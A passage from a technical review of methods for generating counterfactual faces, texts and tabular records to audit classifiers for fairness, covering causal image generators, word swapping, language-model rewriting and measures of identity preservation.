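| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |

The last two rows are controls. The one for brightness tests whether pale skin matters only because it makes the picture lighter. Brightening the whole picture changed even more answers, but equally in both directions, whereas pale skin with black or brown hair pushed nearly all of them towards "attractive".

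The same row shows a weakness in the score. Dash and colleagues argue that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, but that follows only if the score is zero for each individual face. Over a whole test set, switches in opposite directions cancel, so a change that alters almost a fifth of the answers can score close to zero. Kusner and colleagues had rejected a zero average as the weaker criterion.

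The causal model made no difference in this part of the audit, because the graph has no arrows between hair colour, skin and fringe. It mattered in the test of age, where hairline, hair colour and glasses changed along with the face. Making young faces old gave a bias of $-0.136$, and making old faces young gave $0.087$. It is unclear how much each of these attributes contributed.

Dash and colleagues also declined to edit "Male", because a graph for it would have to model shifting social conventions. They object to an earlier graph in which gender causes smiling and narrow eyes. An auditor who wants "same face, other sex" from ImageCFGen has to draw such arrows anyway, and they determine much of how the engineer's image changes. His identity is now split between the attribute list, which records his beard, lack of glasses and expression, and the code, which holds features not on the list,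 such as the shape of his nose.

First, the encoder infers the code, and an imperfect encoder loses some of the man's likeness. Next, the causal model changes his sex in the list of attributes and follows the arrows to update the attributes that depend on it. If the auditor forgot the arrow from sex to beard, the list now describes a bearded woman, and if she added one from sex to smiling, his expression may change for no good reason. Finally, the generator draws the face from the code and the new list. If the code still contains traces of his sex, it conflicts with the list, and the face may look somewhere between male and female.

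Pawlowski and colleagues had combined a causal graph with a different kind of generator, the variational autoencoder. They split the image's noise into a code $z$ for its broad structure and a remainder $u$ for the individual pixels. With $\mathbf{pa}$ for the attributes that cause the image, training maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log p(x \mid \mathbf{pa}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{Q(z \mid x, \mathbf{pa})}\big[\log p(x \mid z, \mathbf{pa})\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z \mid x, \mathbf{pa}) \,\Vert\, P(z)\big).$$

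The encoder $Q$ gives a range of plausible codes instead of a single one. The first term is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from those codes. The second term measures how far the codes are from a fixed distribution $P(z)$ that doesn't depend on the attributes. Penalizing this distance makes the encoder less likely to store information that the decoder already gets from the attributes.

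On its own, such a decoder tends to produce blurred pictures. Pawlowski and colleagues get around this with a neat rule for the edit. If $\mu(z, \mathbf{pa})$ is the picture that the decoder draws, and $\widetilde{\mathbf{pa}}$ are the new attributes, then, with the same pixel variance throughout, the counterfactual is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \big[\mu(z, \widetilde{\mathbf{pa}}) - \mu(z, \mathbf{pa})\big].$$

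The decoder generates two images of the engineer from the same code, one as a man and one as a woman, and the method adds the difference between them to the original photograph. Details that the decoder fails to reproduce, such as a mole, are missing from both images, so the edit leaves them unchanged. This helps preserve the engineer's identity, but it also preserves any traces of the old attribute that the decoder missed, such as stubble.

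Pawlowski and colleagues tested what the graph contributes using handwritten digits that they had altered so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Because they knew the true equations, they could compute the true counterfactuals. When they made the strokes two units thicker, the average pixel error was 17.6 for a model with the full graph and 31.8 for one without the arrow from thickness to brightness. The second model thickened the digits but didn't change their brightness. A model in which neither attribute affected the image left the digits unchanged, and its error was 41.6. They also edited age, sex and brain volume in brain scans, but they did not audit a classifier for fairness. Their framework requires a graph that includes every common cause and a record of every attribute for every image.

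The method worked less well on faces. When Dash and colleagues implemented it for CelebA, it changed hair and skin colour only partly and failed to add a fringe.

### Using many layers of codes

De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, kept the causal graph but replaced the autoencoder with a hierarchical one. Instead of a single code it has a stack, $z_L, \dots, z_1$. The decoder works from the top of the stack downwards, and every layer adds something to the picture in progress, $h$:

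$$h_i = h_{i+1} + f_i(z_i, \mathbf{pa}).$$

The upper layers can determine the general shape and the lower layers the detail, and each layer receives the attributes. The decoder then outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for every pixel. Training maximises the same kind of bound as before, with the stack of layers in place of $z$.

The edit again follows the three steps. The encoder infers the whole stack of codes from the image, and the remainder for each pixel is $\epsilon = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. After the causal model has updated the attributes, the decoder runs through the same stack again and gives a new mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and spread $\tilde{\sigma}$. The counterfactual is $\tilde{x} = \tilde{\mu} + \tilde{\sigma}\epsilon$. Identity is spread over many codes and the remainder, which together can hold much more information about it than 128 numbers can.

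But if the stack describes the image in enough detail, the decoder can redraw it without using the attributes. An edit meant to change the engineer into a woman will then leave the engineer unchanged, which makes it useless for an audit. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that this can happen even when the model follows the attributes in pictures it generates from scratch.

Their remedy is a second round of training. They change attributes at random, generate the counterfactuals, and ask attribute predictors (classifiers that read an attribute from an image) whether the change is visible. Training then adjusts the image model to minimise

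$$-\sum_k \log q_k(\widetilde{\mathbf{pa}}_k \mid \tilde{x}),$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the predictor for attribute $k$ gives to the requested value. A constraint keeps the model from describing the original images any worse than it did before.

One test of this method used chest X-rays and a graph containing age, sex, race and one disease, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which age can cause. Before the extra training, a predictor used to identify the new race from the edited X-rays scored about 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Afterwards it scored 0.87. For sex, the score rose from about 0.92 to 1.00. The gain for race is large, but the predictors that scored the edits had also guided the training, so some improvement was almost certain. Using a predictor to guide training can also exaggerate attributes that the edit wasn't meant to change,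 a fault known as attribute amplification.

A second version of the model treats the codes differently. In the first, their distribution does not depend on the attributes, so a change of sex leaves them alone. In the second it does depend on them, which makes the codes partly an effect of sex. A counterfactual then has to change them too. The method computes the part of each code that the rest does not explain,

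$$U_{z_i} = \frac{z_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

and builds the counterfactual code from that same part and the new attributes. An auditor can now change only the attributes that enter the decoder, only the codes, or both. With handwritten digits, changing both generally matched the request better but was more likely to depart from the original. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues counter this by blending the new codes with the old ones, and the proportions of the blend are up to the user.

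### Running a diffusion model backwards

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. During training, a researcher takes a clean picture $x_0$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon.$$

As $t$ grows, $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the picture disappears. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$ learns to predict the noise, given the attributes $c$, by minimising $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2$. The model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step.

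Many diffusion models add fresh randomness at each step, so there is no single starting point to which a given photograph belongs. A deterministic variant, the denoising diffusion implicit model or DDIM, does away with it. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use this variant as the image generator in a structural causal model. Each step first estimates the clean picture and then mixes back slightly less noise than before:

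$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t).$$

Since nothing here is random, one can run the steps in reverse. From $x_{t-1}$, the network estimates the clean picture and the noise, and mixes them in the proportions for step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_{t-1}, c, t-1),$$

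where $\hat{x}_0$ now comes from $x_{t-1}$. Repeating this turns a photograph into an image $u$ that looks like noise, and the forward steps turn $u$ back into the photograph.

Abduction runs the reverse steps on the engineer's portrait with $c$ set to "man". Action changes $c$ to "woman", along with any attributes that sex has arrows to in the causal graph. Prediction runs the forward steps from the same $u$ with the new attributes.

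The reverse steps need to use his actual sex. In the screening test, the calculation found the right noise only because it subtracted the four points that came from the man's sex. Rasal and colleagues point out that some earlier methods left out the attributes when they inverted the picture, or added random noise to it. With random noise, this man no longer has a single value of $u$.

The image that now holds his identity has as many pixels as the portrait, so it has enough space, but the reversal is only approximate. An exact reverse step would need the network's prediction for $x_t$, the image that the step is meant to produce, so the method uses the prediction for $x_{t-1}$ instead. Each substitution introduces a small error, and the errors can add up. With a perfect noise predictor and unchanged attributes, the method would recover the portrait exactly.

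The larger risk arises on the way forward. According to Rasal and colleagues, $u$ mainly encodes low-level structure, and the network reworks it at every step. Nothing holds the engineer's broader features in place while this goes on, so the woman who emerges might have his pose and lighting but not his face. They therefore add an encoder that summarises the portrait in a second code, $z$, and supply this code unchanged at every step in both directions. Training minimises

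$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, (z, c), t) \rVert^2,$$

in which $\beta$ limits how much the code can carry. A richer code preserves more of the engineer, but it may also preserve the fact that he is a man, and then it works against the edit. One can strengthen the attribute's influence through guidance, which exaggerates its effect at each step, at some cost to the likeness.

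### Editing by written instruction

With many current editors, a user simply types "make this person a woman". An early example is InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model whose developers trained it on pairs of pictures from before and after an edit, together with an instruction that describes the change. Other models had generated both the pictures and the instructions. If $x$ is the picture before the edit and $y$ the one after it, training minimises

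$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, x, \text{instruction}, t)\rVert^2.$$

This is the usual diffusion objective, except that the network sees the original picture and the instruction at every step. (In practice it works on compressed versions of the pictures.)

An instruction-based editor has no attribute list, no causal graph and no step that infers this person's noise, so De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues regard such editors as only informally related to counterfactual inference. The network has access to the original portrait throughout the edit, so the result may well resemble the engineer more than ImageCFGen's version would. But what counts as the same person depends on the training pairs. If the women in those pairs had longer hair and more make-up than the men they replaced, the editor will have learned to make those changes as part of the edit.

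An auditor can try to describe the edit more fully, for example by asking for a softer jaw and no beard while keeping the short hair, the shirt and the tie. This specifies a body-only edit without retraining the model or finding a label for it in CelebA. But the editor may not follow the description. Rasal and colleagues note that text alone is often too imprecise for counterfactual questions, so the auditor has to check the hair and the tie in the finished pictures.

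## How are counterfactual texts and tabular records generated?

An auditor who edits a letter or a table row can list every word or number that changed, but it is harder to decide what should change. Most methods for text skip abduction, the step that infers a person's noise. They edit the words that refer to race or sex and treat the rest of the text as belonging to the individual.

### Swapping words from a list

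The oldest method needs only a list of identity terms. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used 50 of them to test classifiers that estimate how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Their program replaces one term with another wherever it occurs. If $f(x)$ is the estimated probability for a comment $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of its altered versions, the gap for that comment is

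$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)}\,|f(x) - f(x')|.$$

Unlike the flip rate, the gap reflects changes too small to alter the decision. The gap can also be large, as with one classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance.

A swap leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, including words that should have changed. Garg and colleagues mention the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", which takes two coordinated substitutions. Pronouns are also difficult to swap, because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) shows the rule-based program AugLy producing "kiss him friends cheek". If a classifier changes its answer after such an edit, it may be reacting to the broken grammar. Some word lists omit "black"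 and "white" because these words often refer to colours.

### When the correct answer changes too

A grammatical swap can still make a bad test. "That's so gay" is arguably toxic, since people use it as an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A good classifier should label the two sentences differently, so a changed label here is not evidence of unfairness. Training a classifier to treat them alike could harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier might learn to label the insult as non-toxic.

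They address this by concentrating on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic. They reason that an insult based on a stereotype usually applies to only one or a few groups, so most substitutions in a harmless comment will leave it harmless. Their own example is an exception to this rule of thumb, because "That's so straight" is harmless but becomes an insult when "gay" replaces "straight".

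Asymmetric cases also occur in medicine. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, excludes pregnancy and complaints of the testicles, ovaries, prostate and cervix from its gender swaps. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, removed records that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not produce a comparable situation. These exclusions are sensible, but because of them the audits don't cover some of the cases in which a patient's sex matters most.

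### Rewriting whole passages

To move beyond word lists, Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite passages by hand. They used the resulting 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten passages to train BART, a language model with 406 million parameters. The trained model receives a passage, one word in it that refers to a person, and a target such as "man". It must find every other word that refers to the same person and change those too.

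The rewriter does better than a list when a passage mentions more than one person. In the sentence that AugLy garbled, a woman kisses her friend's cheek and then slides in next to her. The rewriter made the woman a man throughout but kept the last "her", which refers to the friend. In a passage about Queen Victoria, it changed her to King Victor, with the right pronouns, and left the mother a woman. On passages that people had also rewritten, its versions were on average 5.2 word edits away from the human ones, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint, another rule-based program. It still makes mistakes, such as "A Asian Austin Powers".

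Qian and colleagues chose not to change words like "surgeon" and "pink", which are only statistically associated with one sex. Similarly, an auditor might change an engineer's sex but keep the engineer on a building site. Qian and colleagues accept that their rewrites can mention people who never existed, such as King Victor, and warn against using such rewrites for tasks that depend on facts, such as detecting misinformation.

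Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, did without the training. They gave a large dialogue model a few examples of rewriting and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". The model returned up to 16 versions of each comment. Automatic filters then picked a version that was close to the original and no longer seemed to mention the group, and three of the researchers rated the results. The ratings for comments that mention Islam were as follows, with Polyjuice, an earlier trained rewriter, for comparison:

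| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam left | Good counterfactual overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Swapping listed words | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Prompted language model | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The word list outperformed the language model, though religion suits a word list because most terms have a Christian counterpart. The two methods did about equally well on comments about Jews, transgender people and other sexual orientations, but raters saw only 20 swapped comments per topic. On these topics, a word list can replace a term without removing the reference. People rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless transgender athletes are the subject, so replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" still alludes to transgender people.

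The language model could make edits that no list would contain, but these sometimes changed too much. It rewrote a comment about Muslim women and headscarves as one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. The new comment is coherent, but both religion and sex have changed, so a change in a classifier's output could be due to either.

The choice of method also affected how biased a commercial toxicity classifier appeared. Its scores fell by 0.08 on average when a word swap removed a reference to Islam from a comment, and by 0.15 when the language model did. Fryer and colleagues suspect that the classifier scores all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap from Islam to Christianity can't reveal.

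### What else a language model changes

Recent audits mostly prompt a general-purpose language model to rewrite the text, which is especially helpful in languages with grammatical gender, where adjectives and job titles have to agree with the person. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) introduces 669 "twins" of invented freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. Each twin is meant to differ from its original only in gendered wording. The edit leaves out first names and career gaps, so it tests how gendered wording affects a search engine's results, but not the effect of other ways a man's profile might differ from a woman's.

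The usual safeguard is to have a language model check whether the edit worked. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts the model that rewrites the text to change one fact, keep everything else, and then report whether the new text contradicts itself. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) uses a second model to check that altered call transcripts keep their meaning.

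*UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers that rely on irrelevant features, includes a human check of 100 rewrites that a language model had already accepted. The rewriter had removed the intended feature in 98 of them. In 6, the edit had changed the correct label, usually by weakening a logical relation between two sentences. Five of these were among the 50 logical-inference items and one was among the 50 online comments. This error rate is fairly low, but it applies only to rewrites that had passed the filter, and a rewrite that keeps its label can still change in tone or length.

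Changes of that kind are common and can bias an audit. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever else they had asked it to change. For example, a rewriter that turns a man's typo-filled application letter into a woman's may also correct the typos. If a screening program then scores the second letter higher only because it has fewer typos, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the program favours women.

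The solution is to rewrite twice. The rewriter changes the woman's letter back into a man's, and the auditor compares the two rewritten letters with each other, leaving the original aside. If $R$ is the program's score, $y$ the original letter, and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ a rewrite of $y$ for a woman, or with $m$ for a man, the estimated effect of being a man for this letter is

$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, w), m)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y, w)\big).$$

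After the second rewrite, both letters are free of typos. Dash and colleagues compared edited faces with redrawn originals for the same reason. Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute. They applied the method to properties such as sentiment, but the first condition is doubtful for race or sex. A rewriter that makes women's letters warmer and men's letters more assertive introduces a difference that a second rewrite won't remove.

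Rickman used a similar precaution on real care records from London. Llama 3 first copied each record as exactly as it could, correcting spelling and punctuation, and then swapped the gender in the corrected copy. Rickman kept only the 617 pairs whose sentences matched in number and word count, apart from gendered words. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender differences, whereas those by Google's Gemma emphasized men's health problems more.

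Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that even a correct rewrite changes a text's wording along with the attribute, and that language models are sensitive to wording. They gave 919 medical exam cases to DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of the model's answers, while paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1 percent, a difference well within chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues had measured a background rate by repeating the same prompt. A paraphrase gives a stricter baseline because it also includes the effect of harmless rewording.

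Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they reanalysed an earlier medical audit this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method can still detect bias, and it found a clear effect of gender on guesses about people's occupations from short biographies. Equal flip rates alone don't rule out such an effect, because they don't show the direction of the changes.

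*EQUITRIAGE* changes the patient's gender and, as a check, separately replaces the patient's name with another that signals the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If the urgency rating changes after the name swap, gender can't be the reason.

### Auditing a model that writes

When the model under test produces text instead of a label, the auditor has to edit its prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes the pairs with a template $T$, which combines the content $C$ of a request with a demographic expression. The two prompts are

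$$x = T(C, a) \quad \text{and} \quad x' = T(C, a').$$

Two freely written answers will rarely match word for word, so the paper requires only that they be similar in what matters for the task. For a reference letter, that might be how strongly it recommends the applicant.

Without such paired prompts, as Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, argue, nobody can separate the effect of the group from the effect of the prompt. Suppose an auditor asks for a memo about a Christian man and a story about a Muslim woman. The story may contain more stereotypes just because it is a story. To see how large this effect can be, they had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write 3,200 texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They then looked at how often stereotyped words appeared in the worst-affected of the four groups:

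| What the prompt asked for | Rate in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|
| Memo from a personnel department | 4% |
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Notes on an incident at work | 13% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |

An auditor who flags models when stereotypes appear in 5 percent of outputs would clear this model on the memos and flag it on the stories. However, these figures measure how often stereotypes appear, not the gap between groups. Across all the prompts, the four groups looked nearly the same. Pairing the prompts would reveal a gap if there were one, but the auditor should still try several kinds of prompt, because a gap might appear in stories and not in memos.

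The auditor also has to control the sampling. A language model picks each word at random, favoring likely ones, and its temperature setting determines how often it picks less likely ones. When Vladimirova and colleagues ran a fixed set of prompts with five random seeds, the worst group's rate varied from 9.4 to 12.5 percent. Both prompts in a pair should therefore use the same temperature and seeds. Single answers are still not comparable, because the texts develop separately after the first word that differs, so the auditor has to average over many answers to each prompt.

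### Neural causal models for tables

Changing only the entry for sex in a table produces the wrong counterfactual whenever sex affects other columns, as it did in the screening test. A neural causal model, which is a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks, recomputes those columns. Its users still have to specify the causal graph, but they don't have to assume a specific effect, such as that being a man adds exactly four points.

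Kher, V and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models*, use two networks. The generator $g$ takes a protected attribute $a$ and noise $u$, and produces the other features $x$. The second network, $q$, works in the opposite direction. It takes an actual record and some fresh randomness $\eta$, and proposes noise that could have produced the record. The counterfactual record is then

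$$x' = g\big(a',\, q(x, a, \eta)\big).$$

For the man with 17 points, $q$ should return noise that represents three extra points, and $g$ should turn this into a score of 13 for a woman. If several noise values fit the record, $q$ returns a range of them, and the man has a range of counterfactual scores.

Nobody can observe the noise, so training has to compare distributions. The records that $g$ generates for men should be distributed like those of real men. The noise that $q$ infers should relate to the records in the same way as the noise that $g$ started from. Another training term applies to the counterfactuals. If the model changes everyone in the data into a woman, the resulting records should be distributed like those of actual women. This requirement is justified only if nothing else influences both sex and the other features.

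For these comparisons, Kher and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two values are:

$$k(x, y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\varrho + \lVert x - y \rVert^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(p, p') + \mathbb{E}\,k(q, q') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(p, q).$$

Here $\varrho$ is a positive constant, $p$ and $p'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $q$ and $q'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

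Several models can satisfy all these demands equally well, so Kher and colleagues add an optional penalty on the distance between each person's counterfactual and actual records:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big\lVert g\big(a_i,\, q(x_j, a_j, \eta_j)\big) - x_j \big\rVert.$$

In the screening test, for example, the man with 17 points is three above the male average of 14. If the noise is spread evenly on both sides of zero, a model could place him three points below the female average of 10, at 7, and flip every other man's score in the same way. It would reproduce women's scores as a group just as well as the model that gives him 13. The penalty favours 13 because it is closer to 17. This seems reasonable, but too much weight on the penalty would move the counterfactual score from 13 towards 17 and hide the effect of sex that the audit is meant to detect.

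Kher and colleagues also use the discrepancy to measure fairness. For each person, they draw several values of the noise, regenerate the record with the actual value of the attribute and with a different value, and compare the two distributions of predictions. Earlier work often compared only the averages, which can be equal even when the distributions differ, as with two normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 2. Counterfactual fairness requires the whole distribution to be the same, so the new measure is closer to the definition.

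Kher and colleagues tested the method on synthetic insurance data and on real crime statistics with 121 features. On average, predictors trained with the new fairness measure had a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than predictors trained with an earlier measure. Both sets of predictors used the same generator, so the comparison supports the fairness measure but not the distance penalty. For the penalty, they report only that it produced records closer to what one would intuitively expect. All the attributes in both datasets were continuous, so it is still unknown how well the method handles categorical attributes such as sex.

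### Asking a language model for the record

A language model can generate a counterfactual record without a causal graph. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) gave Llama 3 8B one record at a time and asked what the record would contain if the person's race had been different. They told the model to change only features that race could plausibly affect and to avoid stereotypes. A program checked each answer against the permitted values, and the model could refine its answer up to five times. The prompt contained no causal rules, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

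To evaluate the results, Anderson and colleagues used the causal violation rate, the share of records that break at least one known link between a cause and its effect:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{record } i \text{ violates at least one link}\big].$$

In data on urinary infections in young children, 127 of 398 generated records (31.9 percent) broke a link. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, 843 of 3,696 generated records (22.8 percent) did. Anderson and colleagues discarded these records.

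The rates look high for records that had been checked several times, but those checks covered only the model's own consistency and the permitted values. The "known" links may also be wrong. Narendra and Chatterjee, who devised the measure, wrote the links by hand, but Anderson and colleagues estimated them from the data with the LiNGAM algorithm, which assumes linear effects and no hidden common causes. If these assumptions fail, a record may count as a violation even though the model was right and the graph was wrong. Anderson and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a practical proxy.

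A counterfactual record can also respect every link and still differ too much from the original. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested language models on a related task from research on explanations, altering a record so that their own prediction about it would change. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but on heart disease records it overshot the necessary change by an average of half the dataset's span. Across all models and datasets, only 2.89 percent of answers made the smallest change that would have worked. The models were not told to make the smallest change, so these figures show what they do by default.

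COMPAS shows how hard the language model's task is. Besides race, each record contains only age, sex and three counts of earlier offences. Race can't affect a person's age or sex, so the model has to estimate how many offences the defendant would have had on file as a member of another race. That depends on policing, neighbourhoods and many other things not in the record. If the model changes the counts, it may be applying a stereotype, which the prompt forbids, but otherwise the counterfactual differs from the original only in race.

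Anderson and colleagues compared flipped records with the language model's records by using each to adjust a predictor's internal activations so that it would depend less on race. Adjustments based on flipped records usually reduced the measured effect of race more, but they lowered accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, compared with at most 2 points for the language model's records. One explanation is that flipped records are unrealistic, so part of the adjustment corrects for their lack of realism. But the language model's records were also fewer and had been filtered, which could explain the difference too, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

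## How is the person kept the same?

An auditor who edits the civil engineer's portrait to show a woman wants to change only the features that depend on sex. Researchers use at least three measures to check that nothing else changed, and an edit can pass one and fail another. Edits often fail because methods that make the new sex or race easier to see tend to exaggerate other features too.

### Noise, face match and attribute list

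In a structural causal model, an edit preserves a person's identity if it reuses the noise inferred from the original photograph during abduction. But nobody can observe the true noise behind a photograph. Rasal and colleagues point out that in their diffusion model, several values of the inferred code can explain the data equally well and lead to different edits.

Face recognition offers a more practical test. A face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that photographs of one person get similar lists. Tan, Rajanala and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing*, use a network called ArcFace to calculate the share of edited faces that match their originals:

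$$\text{match rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\cos\big(f(x_i), f(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}})\big) > \tau\big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding, the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and $\tau$ is the similarity above which two faces count as the same person.

One can also run a classifier on both pictures and count the attributes $A_j$, such as glasses or a smile, on which they differ:

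$$\text{attributes changed} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\big[A_j(x_i) \neq A_j(x_i^{\mathrm{cf}})\big].$$

Tan and colleagues report both measures for edits that add or remove a smile. On CelebA, their method and an earlier one, ACE, each matched 99.9 percent of faces, but ACE changed 2.94 attributes per face and theirs changed 1.63. The formula counts the smile itself, so ACE made about three times as many unwanted changes. On CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 sharper photographs, two older methods rank in opposite orders on the two measures. STEEX matched more faces than DiME (97.6 against 96.7 percent) but changed twice as many attributes (5.27 against 2.63).

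A useful face-recognition network has to recognise people whether or not they are smiling or wearing glasses, so it largely ignores such changes. If an edit gave the engineer glasses and a grin, the network could still match the new image to the original. The attribute list has the opposite weakness, because a different man of about his age with a short beard might match him on nearly every entry.

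Reusing the noise does not guarantee that the edited face will resemble the original either. Rasal and colleagues added glasses to faces or removed them, each time starting from the noise they had inferred for that face. They measured the distance between the edited face and the redrawn original with LPIPS, which compares two images using a network's internal features and gives 0 if they are identical. As they strengthened the edit in two steps, keeping the noise the same, the distance rose from 0.119 to 0.171 and then 0.197. Clearer glasses presumably account for some of this increase.

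A strict face match creates another problem when the edit changes a person's sex. The network relies partly on features such as the jaw, which the edit is supposed to change, so the edits most likely to match are those that change the face least. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* reports a similar problem with measures of distance from the original, which often give better scores to counterfactuals that hardly change. Rasal and colleagues found an extreme case when testing an earlier diffusion method on handwritten digits. The method produced the requested digit only 17 percent of the time, yet it had the best score for recovering the original when they reversed the edit.

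### Training against attribute predictors

In the second round of training, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used attribute predictors to check whether the images edited by their model had the requested values. The reward covered every listed attribute, including those the edit should have left unchanged.

Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) examined the side effects of editing chest X-rays in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*. They trained predictors on real X-rays to identify race, sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), then applied them to edited ones. Their causal graph has no arrows between these three attributes, so changing sex should not affect the other two. In the table, a score of 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

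| X-rays | Race | Sex | Effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Sex changed, no second round | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex changed, original second round | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex changed, corrected second round | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |

After the original second round, the predictors identified race and disease more easily from the edited X-rays than from real ones, an effect called attribute amplification. For example, sick patients look sicker and healthy patients look healthier.

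The cause is the training target. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, and the predictor assigns a 65 percent probability of disease. The record shows only that the patient has the disease, so when the model edits race or sex, training pushes this probability towards 100 percent. The easiest way for the model to raise it is to add more fluid to the image.

An auditor can mistake the extra fluid for bias. Suppose a hospital's classifier misses the mild effusion in a man's X-ray but finds it in the female version, where it is easier to see. The auditor would record a flip and might conclude that the classifier underdiagnoses men. But if she also edited women's X-rays to look male, the classifier would appear to underdiagnose women too. When the classifier is more accurate on edited images in both directions, amplification is a likely explanation.

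Xia and colleagues correct the training by changing the target. For attributes that the edit affects, the target is still the requested value. For every other attribute $a_k$, it is whatever probability the predictor $q_k$ gave for the original image, so the training minimises

$$\ell\big(q_k(a_k \mid x),\, q_k(a_k \mid \tilde{x})\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a measure of classification error. The patient at 65 percent should now stay at 65 percent. As the last row of the table shows, this removed nearly all the amplification without weakening the change of sex.

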